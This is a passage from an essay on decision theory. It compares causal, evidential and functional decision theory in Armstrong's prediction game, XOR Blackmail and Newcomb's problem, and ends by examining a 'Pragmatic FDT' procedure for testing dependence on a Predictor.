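so it keeps playing. It would leave only if it had started out thinking that secret influence was more than 1.25 times as likely as accurate prediction. Since the rules of the game exclude influence, a player that understands its situation well would play for longer than one that suspects a trick.

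Another reply was that the player can't complete its model. Each time it leans towards a word, it expects the Predictor to have forecast that word, so it reverses its choice. Eventually it concludes that its estimate is undefined and walks away. One reader added that the same problem would arise with nothing at stake, since no agent could reliably name the word that an accurate Predictor hadn't forecast.

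But an agent can fail at that task and still know how likely it is to fail. It can estimate that whatever word it names will match the forecast with probability 0.95. Leaving whenever the estimate keeps reversing is also a poor rule, because the agent would leave games it should play. The reversals occur at any accuracy above 1/2, including 0.6, where a round is worth 3 − 4 × 0.6 = 0.6.

Those who blame the model could still say that it contains a false claim, namely that the player would probably have won if it had said the other word. Results from other rounds can't settle whether this claim is false, because a causal theorist denies that they show what would have happened in this one. Calling the claim false assumes that the forecast would have changed with the word, which is the point in dispute. Saying that the player discards part of its model doesn't require that assumption. Causal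 theorists can agree that it does and argue that discarding the correlation is rational, as it is when the son in Nozick's example chooses a career.

### What interpreting the correlation adds

Soares, who helped develop FDT, thinks agents need to represent more than correlations. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), he argued that an algorithm does better if it respects what its outputs cause, which CDT and FDT do but EDT doesn't, and better still if it also respects the world's logical structure, which only FDT does. He acknowledged that no one yet knew how to respect logical structure in general, though it was possible in many simple cases.

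In Armstrong's game, this extra structure brings no further gain when the Predictor models the player, because EDT and FDT both value a word at 3 − 4q. It can matter when an agent has to distinguish correlations that should guide its choice from those that shouldn't. In XOR Blackmail, for example, an EDT agent pays because refusing is evidence of termites.

*Pragmatic FDT* suggests a way to make this distinction without a theory of impossible suppositions. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. It then looks for a mapping under which the output of its own decision process corresponds to the output of some other process in the world. The two processes may use different code, or match only on the decision in question. The agent can test a proposed mapping by looking for inputs on which the processes differ, and can use randomised trials to check whether a Predictor is relying on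 a superficial correlation.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent using this method takes one box if the Predictor simulates it. If the Predictor instead relies on a gene that is 99.9% correlated with two-boxing, the agent takes both boxes, because it has no evidence that the gene would vary with its decision. The method is therefore a practical test for dependence, although a causal theorist could still deny that passing the test gives the agent any influence over the prediction.

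The published procedure, applied literally, doesn't make a player leave Armstrong's game. The player first calculates the value of CDT's recommended act, which is at least 1. It then finds that the Predictor is modelling it, and uses the mapping to work out that saying a word is worth −0.8 and leaving is worth 0. Leaving is now its best option, but the procedure lets it use the mapping only if that option beats the original value. Since 0 is less than 1, the player follows CDT's advice and says a word. To leave, it would have to recalculate the value of CDT's recommended act using the mapping, and compare leaving with −0.8.
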